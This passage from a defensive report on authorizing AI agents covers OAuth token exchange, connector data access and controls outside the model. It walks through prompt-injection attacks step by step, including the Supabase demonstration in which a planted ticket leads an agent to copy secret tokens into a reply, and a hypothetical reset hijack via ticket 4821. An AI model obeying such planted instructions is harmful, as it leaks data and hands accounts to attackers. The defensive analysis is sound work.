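Consent is a weak safeguard when users don't pay attention to what they approve. NIST's specialists warn that users who face constant approval requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. Kasselman and colleagues add that clicking "approve" in the agent's own window is not authorization. The authorization server still has to issue a grant that reflects the approval, because otherwise the target system has only the agent's claim as evidence that anyone agreed.

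### Why a connector must not pass the token on

The ticketing connector has to call a separate system that stores the tickets. Forwarding the worker's token would be the easiest way, but MCP forbids it, and MCP's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. If the ticketing system accepts tokens issued for the connector, a client can call it directly and bypass the connector's checks, such as request limits. The ticketing system's log may show the wrong source for calls. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use it at the others.

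Token exchange avoids these problems by replacing the token at each step. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues set out this internet standard in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The connector sends the worker's token to the authorization server, names the ticketing system as the target, and can request narrower scopes. If the server's policy allows the exchange, it issues a new token for the ticketing system. In one example in the standard, the new token lasts one minute.

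The connector's developer also chooses whether to include a second token in the request to identify the party acting for the worker. If it is included, the authorization server can issue a token that names both. Otherwise, the standard allows only what it calls impersonation, in which the new token names the worker alone and the ticketing system treats the caller as the worker. This choice affects whether an investigator can later tell from the log if a person or an agent closed a ticket.

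Exchange also complicates revocation. Jones and colleagues do not tie the new token to the old one, so if the identity team revokes the worker's original token, the exchanged one may keep working until it expires. A company that wants revocation to reach every token has to build that feature itself or choose products that include it. Otherwise, its main protection is to issue exchanged tokens that expire quickly.

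### When one agent calls another

An agent that hands work to a second agent can use token exchange too. The new token can name the user, the current agent and, nested inside, the agents that acted before. But the standard allows the target system to consider only the user and the current agent when it decides on access, and the earlier agents are listed for information.

This matters when the agents have different permissions. Suppose an administrator, who may read all 40 tables, starts the helpdesk agent, which may read five. The helpdesk agent passes part of the job to a returns agent, which may read 12 tables, including three of the helpdesk agent's five. If authority could only shrink along the chain, the returns agent could read only those three tables for this job. But a database that checks only the administrator's and the returns agent's permissions will allow all 12. To limit the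 returns agent to three, the authorization server has to write the narrower limit into the new token's scopes, which the standard permits but does not require.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, looked for protection of this kind in three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and in MCP's July 2026 authorization rules. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model's output and asked whether anything else would confine the agent. They ran the scenario in LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. None of the three frameworks had built-in confinement. MCP did better because each token works at only one connector, which checks it outside the model. However, MCP has no mechanism for narrowing permissions as they pass from one agent to the next.

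The paper also presents a broker that issues a narrower token each time one agent hands work to another. In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised second agent could perform all of them if it held the first agent's credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The difference is this large because the simulation gave the first agent a credential for every action, so it does not show how much a typical company's agents could reach. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. Their ratings of the standards also involve judgment, and MCP gets partial credit for revocation in one table but none in another.

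Their finding about the frameworks is easier to accept, partly because none of the three is presented as an authorization system. It means that whoever builds an agent with one of them has to add the limits. At the retailer, that would be the platform vendor for its hosted product and the retailer's developers for anything they build.

### Where the user's identity disappears

A connector can require users to sign in without using their permissions to access the data. For example, the retailer's database connector could require each worker to sign in through OAuth and then query the database with one stored password. The connector would receive each worker's identity, but every query would reach the database as "helpdesk". Each worker's limits would then apply only if the connector's code enforced them.

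MCP does not prevent this. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) explains that MCP does not specify how the connector authenticates to the system behind it. The connector may use an API key, a fixed secret string that gives access to whoever presents it. An application owner therefore needs to ask the connector provider both how users sign in and which identity that system receives.

Okta's study suggests that such fixed secrets were common in 2025. Winterford and colleagues examined the GitHub descriptions of third-party plugins that connect Microsoft's Security Copilot to other companies' security products. They found that 75% supported API keys, 20% a username and password, and 5% OAuth. Administrators using a key or password had to create it in the security product and upload it to Microsoft, which sent it with every request.

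Okta profits when companies replace such secrets with managed identities. Plugins for one security assistant in mid-2025 are also not representative of connectors in late 2026, and the percentages do not show how much access customers gave each key. Okta acknowledges that a key is better than a password, because administrators can often limit its scope and revoke it without disabling the account behind it. But many keys stop working if somebody deletes that account, which gives a company a reason to keep old accounts active.

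More recent evidence suggests that replacing keys with OAuth is not enough. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 measurement by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers. More than 40% offered tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth-enabled servers the researchers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

Deploying organisations cannot fix all of this themselves. Okta attributes the low use of OAuth partly to the makers of the security products, who had not updated the authentication methods they offered. A customer could limit the key's permissions and replace the key regularly, but could not choose OAuth until the maker supported it.

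### How far the standards have come

The standards are largely ready for one agent acting for a signed-in employee. The main recent addition to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an optional extension that gives companies central control over connector access. Ordinarily, each employee authorizes each connector separately. With the extension, the employee signs in once to the company's identity provider, the system that manages employee logins. The agent platform then asks the provider for a signed statement that this employee may use a particular connector. The provider checks company policy before issuing the statement, and the platform exchanges it for an access token from the connector's authorization server.

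The identity team thus takes over a decision that each worker used to make, and can withdraw an employee's access to every connector in one place. According to the documentation, this takes effect immediately, although a token already issued may presumably remain valid until it expires. In June, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting the extension. Atlassian has added it to its connector as a private beta. Okta also has an interest in the extension, since current and former Okta staff wrote the underlying proposal and the company sells a version of it.

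Standards for chains of agents are less mature. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) finds no common rules for preserving and validating the record of who delegated to whom. Both are individual proposals to the IETF. The more general draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced further. An IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version in September 2026, but it is still a draft.

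NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. A retailer writing a contract today can require OAuth and token exchange by name, but not compliance with a NIST guide on agent identity, because NIST has not finished one.

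### Borrowing the user's rights

Delegated access limits an attack to what the invoking user is allowed to do, but an attacker can still use that user's permissions, as the ServiceNow attacker used the administrator's.

Delegation is not always the safest choice. A service account that can read only profiles and sign-in events exposes two tables, while an agent that inherits an administrator's full access exposes all 40. The application owner can reduce that risk by giving the agent its own narrow permissions, which apply even when an administrator invokes it. Administrators can also use an ordinary account for routine work with agents, and the identity team can require this.

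Even the support worker's three tables contain a lot that an attacker might want, including the home addresses in customer profiles. Unless row-level security or the connector restricts the query to one customer, hostile text in a ticket could lead the agent to look up another customer's address. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocked the confused-deputy attack in their tests, but a permission check can do that only when the attacker wants something outside the agent's grant. The support worker is allowed to look up any customer's address, so a query for the wrong customer would pass the check.

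## Do existing data-access rules still apply when a tool reaches another store?

The rules still bind the company. If the retailer has barred support staff from reading payment history, or promised customers that it will delete tickets after two years, connecting an agent changes neither commitment. But their enforcement depends on the path the data takes. A database applies its rules to queries from accounts those rules cover. It can't control a copy of the data in a search index or a sentence the agent has pasted into a ticket.

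The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that when agents move information between tools, accountability for that information "does not automatically follow existing data governance assignments". At the retailer, the customer-records team is responsible for the customer database. If a connector copies sign-in events into the platform vendor's index, the team may not know that the copy exists and may have no account on the system that holds it.

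### Row-level security and the Supabase demonstration

Row-level security is a database rule that decides, row by row, what each account may read or change. On a table of support tickets, the rule might require the customer number in each row to match that of the customer who signed in. The database adds this condition to every query, so a customer who asks for all tickets receives only their own, even if the application's developer forgot to filter the results. Administrators can exempt an account from these rules, for example for maintenance jobs that must process every row.

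In July 2025 the security company General Analysis showed what can happen when an agent uses an exempt account. Its demonstration involved Supabase, which hosts databases for application developers, and Supabase's MCP server. Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a developer who uses the coding tool Cursor to look through support tickets stored in such a database. The attack went as follows:

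1. The attacker submitted a support ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it.
2. The developer asked Cursor's agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent fetched them through the connector under an account called "service_role", which bypasses all row-level security.
4. Following the attacker's instructions, the agent read a private table of integration tokens, the secrets an application uses to sign in to other services, and added its contents to the ticket as a new message.
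5. The attacker opened the ticket and read the tokens.

The database had sensible access rules for everyone else. According to the security vendor Pomerium, customers could only create their own tickets and messages, and human support staff could read and answer tickets but could not access sensitive tables. So a support worker who fell for the same message could not have leaked the tokens.

This was a demonstration, not a breach. Supabase replied that September, in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), that it knew of no report of a customer losing data through MCP. That is some reassurance, but such a leak would be easy to miss because the database log would show only valid queries from an authorized account.

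Supabase also rejected the suggestion that MCP bypasses row-level security. It wrote that the rules "remain fully enforced", although the connector may run at a higher privilege, as it did here. Both claims are accurate. The database applied its rules, but they exempted the account the agent used, so they did not protect the stolen tokens. The agent needed a different account, and the row rules did not need to change. Supabase shares the blame for the choice of account because General Analysis used the connector's default set-up.

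Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings against following embedded commands, tested these warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It acknowledged that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It had also introduced three settings that work outside the model: one makes access read-only, one limits it to a single project, and one controls which groups of tools the agent receives.

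Read-only mode would have stopped this leak, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. Willison acknowledged that Supabase's documentation already recommended it when the demonstration appeared, but he still considered a read-only connection an enormous risk. At the retailer, for example, an agent with a read-only database connector could still use the separate ticketing connector to post whatever it has read.

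Supabase's main advice was never to connect an agent to production data (the live records of real customers). It built the connector for developers testing applications, but it admitted that many of them work directly on live databases with no security team to stop them. The retailer cannot follow this advice because its helpdesk agent needs live data to help anyone sign in.

The changes Supabase said it was planning would be more useful to the retailer. They include access tokens limited to particular tools and data, a stricter mode for projects with real customer data, and a connector that would use a database's existing permissions and row rules. *Supabase MCP Puts Agent Permissions In The Product Surface* (May 2026) still describes the connector's value as depending on the three older settings.

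The same question arises with BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, as with Supabase. In a discussion on Google's developer forum, *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a customer reported that a test user could read a BigQuery table through Google's workplace assistant without having permission to read it directly. Another participant explained that the assistant uses its own service account, so BigQuery does not automatically apply the user's row and column restrictions. The suggested remedy was to add a column to each table recording who may see each row. The answer is not an official statement from Google, but the customer fairly described the work involved when complaining about having to amend every existing table.

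For the helpdesk agent, the database administrator can issue an account that the row rules cover. But if the rules depend only on who the support worker is, the agent could still look up any customer, because support staff may do so. To confine the agent to the customer in ticket 4821, the agent platform would have to take the customer number from the ticket's own record and pass it to the database, where a row rule could compare it with each row. The model must not be able to change that number, because hostile text in the ticket could cause it to supply another one.

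### Live queries and copied data

A live-query connector sends each question to the source system when the user asks it. A copying connector reads the source in advance and stores the contents in a search index for the agent to search. Google Cloud warns customers of Gemini Enterprise, the assistant in the forum discussion, that live queries may give poorer search results than searching a copy. But when an agent searches a copy, the source system doesn't check each request.

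Microsoft offers both kinds for its Copilot assistant. According to Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview*, its live connectors use MCP, sign in as the individual user, are read-only and do not copy data. The source system enforces all permissions, so an employee who loses access to a ticket should immediately be unable to fetch it through Copilot.

The user's identity matters as much here as the live query. Supabase's connector also queried the database live, but it used an account exempt from the row-level access rules, so those rules gave no protection.

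A connector that copies data usually needs an account with broad access, because it has to read everything before anybody asks a question. For example, before OpenAI's Microsoft Teams connector copies data into ChatGPT, an administrator grants it permission to read all chat and channel messages. Somebody then has to recreate the access rules for the copy.

Existing access rules may not carry over automatically when a connector copies data from another store. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* says that each copied item carries an access control list (ACL) and that Copilot shows the item only to people who have access in the source system. But Microsoft's documentation for the connector that copies ServiceNow tickets says it cannot read ServiceNow's ACL rules for any ticket or table. An administrator has to write replacement rules, based on the user's role or on fields such as who opened the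 ticket and who is assigned to it. The set-up instructions also suggest optional roles for the copying account so that ACLs do not block items from the index.

In AppOmni's demonstration, ServiceNow's ACL did stop the attacker from opening the restricted ticket directly. The copied index has that protection only if an administrator has recreated it correctly. One option, "Everyone", applies no permissions, and Microsoft advises using it only for isolated tests. By default, the connector reduces the exposure by copying only active tickets from roughly the past six months, without comments or attachments.

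Even correct permissions go out of date. Google's documentation describes three changes that reach the copy at different times:

- If an employee leaves a group, the index learns of it from an identity sync, which administrators can schedule at intervals from 30 minutes to seven days.
- If somebody deletes a record at the source, the copy survives until the next full sync, which can also be up to seven days away.
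- New and edited records arrive through incremental syncs, by default every three hours. These carry neither deletions nor changes to users and groups.

An index can therefore have current content but outdated permissions. If a support worker moves to the warehouse on Monday morning, just after a weekly identity sync, she could still find new tickets in the index all week. Workers are unlikely to report having too much access, whereas a new support worker who cannot find any tickets will complain, so that error tends to get fixed.

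Microsoft's ServiceNow connector has the same weakness, because only its full crawls update permissions. ServiceNow also sells connectors that copy content from other companies' products so that it can be searched from ServiceNow's platform. ServiceNow's *Create a user permission crawl for an external content connector* warns that retrieving permissions may take hours or days. Seven of ServiceNow's connectors, including those for Slack and Amazon's S3 storage service, do not retrieve user or group permissions. For Confluence Cloud, a wiki product, the connector retrieves permissions only for users who have made their email addresses visible to everyone.

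Some products offer both live access and synced data, with separate controls for each. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, restricting an app's live actions does not necessarily restrict information from synced data, and choosing what to sync does not necessarily restrict live actions. An administrator who switches off live ticket searches may believe that the agent has lost access to tickets when it can still search the synced copy. OpenAI advises school districts to avoid syncing highly sensitive sources, or any source before they have finished a data governance review.

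The data owner may have no part in the decision to connect. Microsoft's live connectors, which cover products such as Intercom, Linear and Notion, are on by default. Administrators have seven days to review a new one before employees can use it, so the retailer's support department could find its Intercom tickets available in Copilot if nobody in IT objects within a week. Employees still have to sign in and can see only what Intercom lets them see, so the risk is modest. Topedia's *Self-Serve Sync Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Preview)* describes a feature that now lets individual employees have the content they can access copied into Microsoft's index without an administrator initiating it. Disconnecting deletes the copy.

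### Confidentiality labels and data-loss rules

Permissions are often far broader than anyone intended. In December 2026, after a joke video about Copilot leaking a list of layoffs spread on TikTok, John (2026) reported in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that security experts consider the underlying risk real. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that can include a lot they never knew existed. An agent that respects every permission can still turn up a file somebody shared with the whole company by mistake.

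Companies try to limit this with sensitivity labels, which mark a file or email as "Confidential", for example, and with data-loss prevention (DLP) rules, which set how a product handles content that carries a label or matches a pattern. A label may have no effect by itself. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check what usage rights the label grants and whether a DLP rule covers Copilot before they promise the legal department that Copilot cannot read a file. A company may have labelled its files carefully for years and written rules for email, but none for the assistant. Even with the right rule in place, according to Bertram, information can leak through citations, file titles and documents that users upload into a prompt.

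Some companies had correctly configured Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat not to process emails labelled confidential, but in early 2026 it summarised such emails if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft blamed an error in its code in an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. When the site's author tested the rule after the fix, Copilot replied that it had found an email on the subject but could not disclose the contents.

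Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorized to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That is plausible, because the users had written the emails themselves. Microsoft also said its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with the failure of a rule meant to keep confidential text away from the assistant, whoever was asking. Once Copilot has summarised a confidential draft, the user can easily paste the summary into a document for a wider audience.

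The case helps assign responsibility because the customers had done their part by labelling the emails and writing the rule. They could not correct Microsoft's code, but they could test the rule in more than one folder. According to Office365ITPros, Microsoft could also have done this, since Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential messages.

Rules that depend on labels also miss files that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft is planning a control to keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Cowork, an agent within Copilot, if Microsoft's scanning has already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft estimates a January 2027 release. Until then, a company that relies on labels to protect data from Cowork depends on its employees to apply them.

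None of this automatically applies to the helpdesk agent. If the retailer's agent platform comes from another vendor, a DLP rule written for Copilot does not affect it. The ticketing and database connectors may return text without labels, leaving the platform nothing to check. The application owner has to find out whether each connector passes labels on and whether the platform acts on them.

### Purpose, retention and location

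A database can check who is requesting a record, but usually not why. The retailer's customers gave their addresses for deliveries, and data-protection law may restrict other uses. Suppose a support manager asks the helpdesk agent for every customer near a new shop so that the marketing team can invite them to the opening. The database returns the addresses because the manager is allowed to read them. Only a policy document and employees' judgement limited what the addresses could be used for, and an employee might have hesitated before opening 5,000 records one at a time. A connector limited to one customer's sign-in status would make this misuse much harder.

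Retention rules fail when copies of data remain after the original is deleted. If the retailer deletes a ticket after two years, a copied index still holds it until the next full sync. A live query avoids this, but the agent platform's logs may keep the ticket's text for years after the ticket system deletes it. CoSAI says an agent's session history, including its intermediate steps and tool calls, may count as a record under data regulations. It makes the organisation's governance staff responsible for deciding how long to keep these logs, and the platform provider responsible for supplying the controls.

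Disconnecting an account may not remove a copy either. Topedia reports that Microsoft's self-serve connectors delete the copy when a user disconnects. But OpenAI says an administrator-managed sync in ChatGPT can continue for other authorized users after one employee disconnects.

Copying data may also break a rule about where it must stay. Google asks the customer to choose a storage region for copied data, such as the EU, the US or "global". An administrator who chooses "global" for a database that the retailer has promised to keep in the EU breaks that promise, even though the original stays where it is. For ChatGPT, OpenAI says that the location of synced data depends on the app, the type of connection and the workspace's configuration, so a company needs to check each connector separately.

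Data can leave through the prompt too. Copilot sometimes sends a search query based on the user's prompt to an external web search service. *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* (Bertram, 2026) describes a DLP rule that blocks the search when the prompt contains, for example, a credit card number, though Copilot can still answer from internal documents. Someone has to create that rule, and the database an employee copied the number from does not help enforce it.

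### Answers written where more people can read them

When an agent writes an answer into another system, that system's permissions determine who can read it. Suppose the fraud team has blocked a customer's account, and a supervisor who may read fraud flags asks the helpdesk agent why the customer cannot sign in. If the agent replies only to the supervisor, it has followed the access rules. If it also adds the reason to the ticket, every support worker can read it, and so can the customer if the note is public. The database correctly checked the supervisor's rights, and the ticketing system will correctly apply its own rules to the note, but neither checks whether the note's readers are allowed to see fraud flags.

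The restricted text escaped this way in both the ServiceNow and Supabase demonstrations, but a helpful agent that documents its work will also leak restricted text on its own, without an attacker.

Microsoft has a partial answer for documents. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since July 2026, files Copilot generates have inherited the highest sensitivity label in the data it used. In Kusenberg's test with invented data about an acquisition, Copilot produced a Word report already marked "Highly Confidential". This method is cautious, because even a harmless summary receives the same label as its most sensitive source. But it only classifies the result, and Kusenberg notes that keeping Copilot away from the source requires data loss prevention (DLP). Label inheritance also wouldn't help with a note in the retailer's ticketing system, which may not support Microsoft's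 labels.

The same problem occurs between agents. CoSAI wants the controls on data from users to also apply to information that one agent passes to another, including tool output and retrieved documents. Platform providers would supply those controls and application developers would configure them. More ambitious systems track where each piece of information came from and restrict where it may go. Without such a system, the application owner's simplest protection is to use separate tools for internal notes and customer replies, so that staff need to review only the replies.

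### Conclusions drawn from permitted records

Combining records can reveal something that no single record contains. Anthropic's hypothetical agent worked out salaries partly from misplaced offer letters, but this can also happen when every record is stored where it should be.

Suppose a customer's former partner still knows enough about her to impersonate her when contacting support. Her sign-in records show that she now connects from a different town, her orders include a new delivery address, and in an old ticket she asked how to remove the partner from the account. Each record has an ordinary use, and support staff are allowed to read all of them. If a support worker asks the agent to "summarise what has changed on this account", it could state in a short paragraph that she has left her partner and where she now lives. A careless worker might then read that paragraph to the former partner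 over the phone.

An employee handling a sign-in problem would have little reason to open all three screens, but the agent may run the extra queries on every request.

Access rules are poorly suited to preventing an agent from combining sensitive data across stores, since each rule covers a single table, file or ticket. The customer-records team can judge whether sign-in events are sensitive, and the support department can judge the tickets, but no one has asked either team about the two together. Ten stores have 45 possible pairs, so reviewing every combination in advance is unrealistic. The application owner can limit the problem by giving the agent only the fields a task needs. For example, an agent explaining a lockout needs the number and time of failed sign-ins, but not their location.

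### Who has to restore each rule

The table shows what happens to each kind of rule when an agent reaches a data store through a connector, and who at the retailer or its suppliers can restore the rule.

| Type of rule | Where it is normally enforced | Does it survive a connector? | Who must restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control list | The system that holds the item | Yes, for live queries under the user's identity. In a copy, only if the connector carries it over, and only as of the last refresh | The connector provider supports it; the index administrator sets the rules and the schedule |
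| Row-level security | The database | Yes, unless the connector's account is exempt | The database administrator issues a suitable account; the connector provider must accept it |
| Confidentiality label or DLP rule | Each product that processes the content | Only if that product reads the label and has a rule for it | The security team writes and tests the rule; the vendor fixes faults in its code |
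| Purpose | Mostly policy and staff judgement | No | The application owner, by narrowing the tools, with the data owner's agreement |
| Retention | The source's deletion process | Not in copies until they refresh, nor in the agent's logs | Governance staff set the period; the platform provider supplies deletion controls |
| Location | The choice of storage region | Not for copies or web searches, unless somebody configures it | The administrator who sets up the connector |
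| Limits on who reads the answer | The place where the answer is written | The source's rules do not follow the text | The application owner |
| Limits on combining data | Usually nowhere | There is seldom a rule to carry over | The application owner and the data owners together |

CoSAI discusses a case close to the retailer's, in which a prompt injection makes a customer-facing chatbot expose personal data from a connected database. It holds the application developer accountable for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation accountable for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could access. That division is sensible, but it leaves open who within the organisation is accountable. At the retailer it could be the customer-records team, the support department, IT or the manager of support systems, and each might reasonably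 assume it was one of the others.

The data owners are the natural choice to decide which records the helpdesk agent may use, since they already decide this for employees. To do so, they need to know how each connector accesses and stores the data. Before the customer-records team approves the database connector, the application owner should tell the team which account the connector uses and whether the row rules cover that account. The support department needs to know whether the ticketing connector queries tickets live or copies them, where any copies are stored, and how long a withdrawn permission can remain in effect. If the vendor says seven days, the department can ask for a shorter interval or keep its most sensitive tickets out of the index.

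## Which controls work outside the model, and who can operate them?

Suppose a stranger poses as a customer and opens ticket 4821, saying she cannot sign in and asking for the reset link to go to a new email address. A support worker tells the helpdesk agent to get the customer back into her account. The agent reads the ticket, sees in the database that the account is locked, and proposes calling the reset tool with the customer's account number and the stranger's email address. If the call goes through, the stranger takes over the account.

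Several controls outside the model could stop this call or limit the damage. They act at different points, and different people have to set them up.

### Which connectors may join

The agent can call the reset tool only because somebody attached the connector that offers it. If employees could attach any connector, a malicious connector might offer a tool with the same name and receive the customer's details. Restricting employees to a list of approved connectors prevents this.

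Metere proposes a stricter version, in which a connector has to prove that it belongs on the list. The connector publishes a short signed statement of its identity and of how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before using the connector, the host checks that:

- the signature is valid and comes from a key the deploying organisation already trusts;
- the holder of that key may vouch for the stated level of sensitivity;
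- that level is high enough for the data involved;
- the statement covers the address the host has connected to, if it names any addresses.

The host repeats the check on later calls and logs each decision. It refuses a connector that fails the check in strict mode, but only warns in permissive mode.

In Metere's tests, the host rejected all 12 invalid statements. It also rejected 27,025 disguised tool names invented by a language model, as expected of a program that accepts only exact matches. More usefully, the tests exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which did not check the connector's address. The main weakness is that public connectors do not publish these statements. Metere's company, Enclawed, therefore approved Google's Gmail connector through its own signed configuration, and the retailer would have to do much the same.

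Approval can also become outdated. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a company can inspect a locally installed connector and fix its version, whereas the operator of a remote connector can change its behaviour at any time. The retailer runs the database connector on its own servers, while the platform vendor hosts the ticketing connector, so the retailer can rely on its approval of the database connector for longer. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a 2026 design for running agents on server clusters, the tool gateway stores a fingerprint of each approved tool's description and argument schema. The fingerprint can reveal a changed description, but not a change to the code behind the same description.

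### Checking the tool and its arguments

The application owner can remove tools the agent does not need, such as one that exports the customer table. Uppala's proxy enforced such limits without relying on the model. But the retailer cannot remove the reset tool, because resetting accounts is part of the agent's job. The stranger's reset would pass if the software checked only that the tool exists and that its arguments have the right format. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) warns that an agent can become a confused deputy when these are the only checks.

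A tool gateway can examine the call more closely. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway sends the identities of the agent and the user, the tool's name and its arguments to a policy engine. This separate program decides whether to allow the call. The retailer's policy might let support workers reset customers' accounts but not administrators', and limit them to 20 resets an hour. The stranger's reset would still pass, because this worker is allowed to reset this account.

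Only the email address is wrong. *ToolFence* (2026) offers a way to catch this by letting a policy fix each argument's value in advance, require it to come from a particular field in another tool's result, or leave the choice to the model. The retailer could require the email address to come from the customer's database record and let the model write the accompanying message. The gateway would then refuse the stranger's address regardless of what the ticket said.

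It would also refuse a customer who really had lost access to her old address, and a worker would have to verify her identity some other way. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, found a similar problem in a banking test, where the gateway blocked all seven harmful calls but also a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

Kodathala runs the gateway on a separate machine so the agent cannot read or change the policy. This helps only if the agent has no other way to act. When two agent products still had their built-in tools for files, commands and web access, the model used those and never called the gateway. Whoever configures the platform has to turn these tools off.

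*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes that two parties write the policy. The owner of the data policy sets the limits on what any agent may do, and the builder of a particular agent can tighten those limits but not loosen them. At the retailer, the customer-records team could ban resets to addresses that are not on file, and the application owner could not lift the ban.

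### AGENTCAP: permission for one call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines several of these checks. The model proposes a call and picks its purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine checks the agent, the purpose, the source of sensitive arguments and the agent's other permissions. If all pass, the engine issues a signed token for that action, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. In the paper's sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The gateway refuses payment to a recipient who appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction note, and not in the user's request or another trusted source.

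Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on two benchmarks that plant hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, covering banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked tasks, and Suresh and Gao added 51 ordinary ones.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AGENTCAP | Successful attacks with AGENTCAP | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
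|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AGENTCAP completed 78% of ordinary tasks, compared with 68% for Progent, an earlier system in which a language model writes the policy for each task. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate arguments that the model had not predicted.

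These results are probably better than a company should expect at first. Suresh and Gao knew the benchmark's tools and user tasks when they wrote their policies, while the retailer cannot foresee everything its staff will ask. They also ran each test only once, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence.

Of the attacks that still worked, some aimed only to make the agent write misleading text, which AGENTCAP does not check. Others changed arguments the policy did not protect, and the rest supplied values through fields that nobody had marked as untrusted. Better policies could have stopped the last two groups, but policies are easy to get wrong. An analysis tool that comes with AGENTCAP found that even a sample customer-service policy with only eight permissions contained conflicting rules that made it impossible to delete a customer.

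AGENTCAP lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal and, by default, isolates the agent after three refusals in a row. This stops an attacker from probing for gaps, but a customer might be able to shut down a helpdesk agent by filing a few hostile tickets.

### Permissions derived from the request

AGENTCAP's policy covers everything the agent might legitimately do. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) aims to limit the agent to what the current request justifies, which is the task limit *T* in the effective-permission rule. Its system turns each request into a short-lived certificate listing the action types, records and amounts permitted. The system hides tools the certificate does not cover and checks each proposed call against it. A request to find out why a customer cannot sign in would permit reading her record but not resetting her account.

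A certificate can only narrow the agent's existing permissions. A mistake in the certificate cannot add new permissions, but it can leave the agent with more than the request justified.

Zhu and Wang ran 34 invented tasks three times with each of three open-weight models. Of the 306 trials, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request. None of those 198 ended in a completed unsafe action, but the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts for later review. In the 108 legitimate trials, the agent never finished the task without review. It produced 36 drafts and failed in most of the other trials, usually because the model sent a malformed call.

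The finding of zero unsafe actions is weak evidence for certificates, because Zhu and Wang added them to a gateway that already held risky changes for review and did not run the same models on that gateway alone. In a separate scripted test of 176 cases, the gateway alone also completed no unsafe actions. Adding certificates in that test did hide about three quarters of the tools, and it increased the median processing time only from 0.17 to 0.25 milliseconds. With real models, most of the delay comes from the models, and the 95th-percentile run time ranged from 10 to 50 seconds depending on the model.

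The models had trouble writing precise certificates. They identified the type of action correctly in 73–85% of cases, but the exact records in only 18–58%. When Zhu and Wang rescored the trials under stricter rules, unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but legitimate drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. For now, the retailer would probably do better to give the agent narrow tools than to rely on a model to work out the limits of each request.

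### Tracking where data came from

The rule about reset addresses works only because someone knew in advance that the address mattered. Information-flow tracking applies more general rules. Software outside the model records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, then checks those records before the agent acts. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, applied this approach to agents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both to Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models so that the one planning the work never reads untrusted text.

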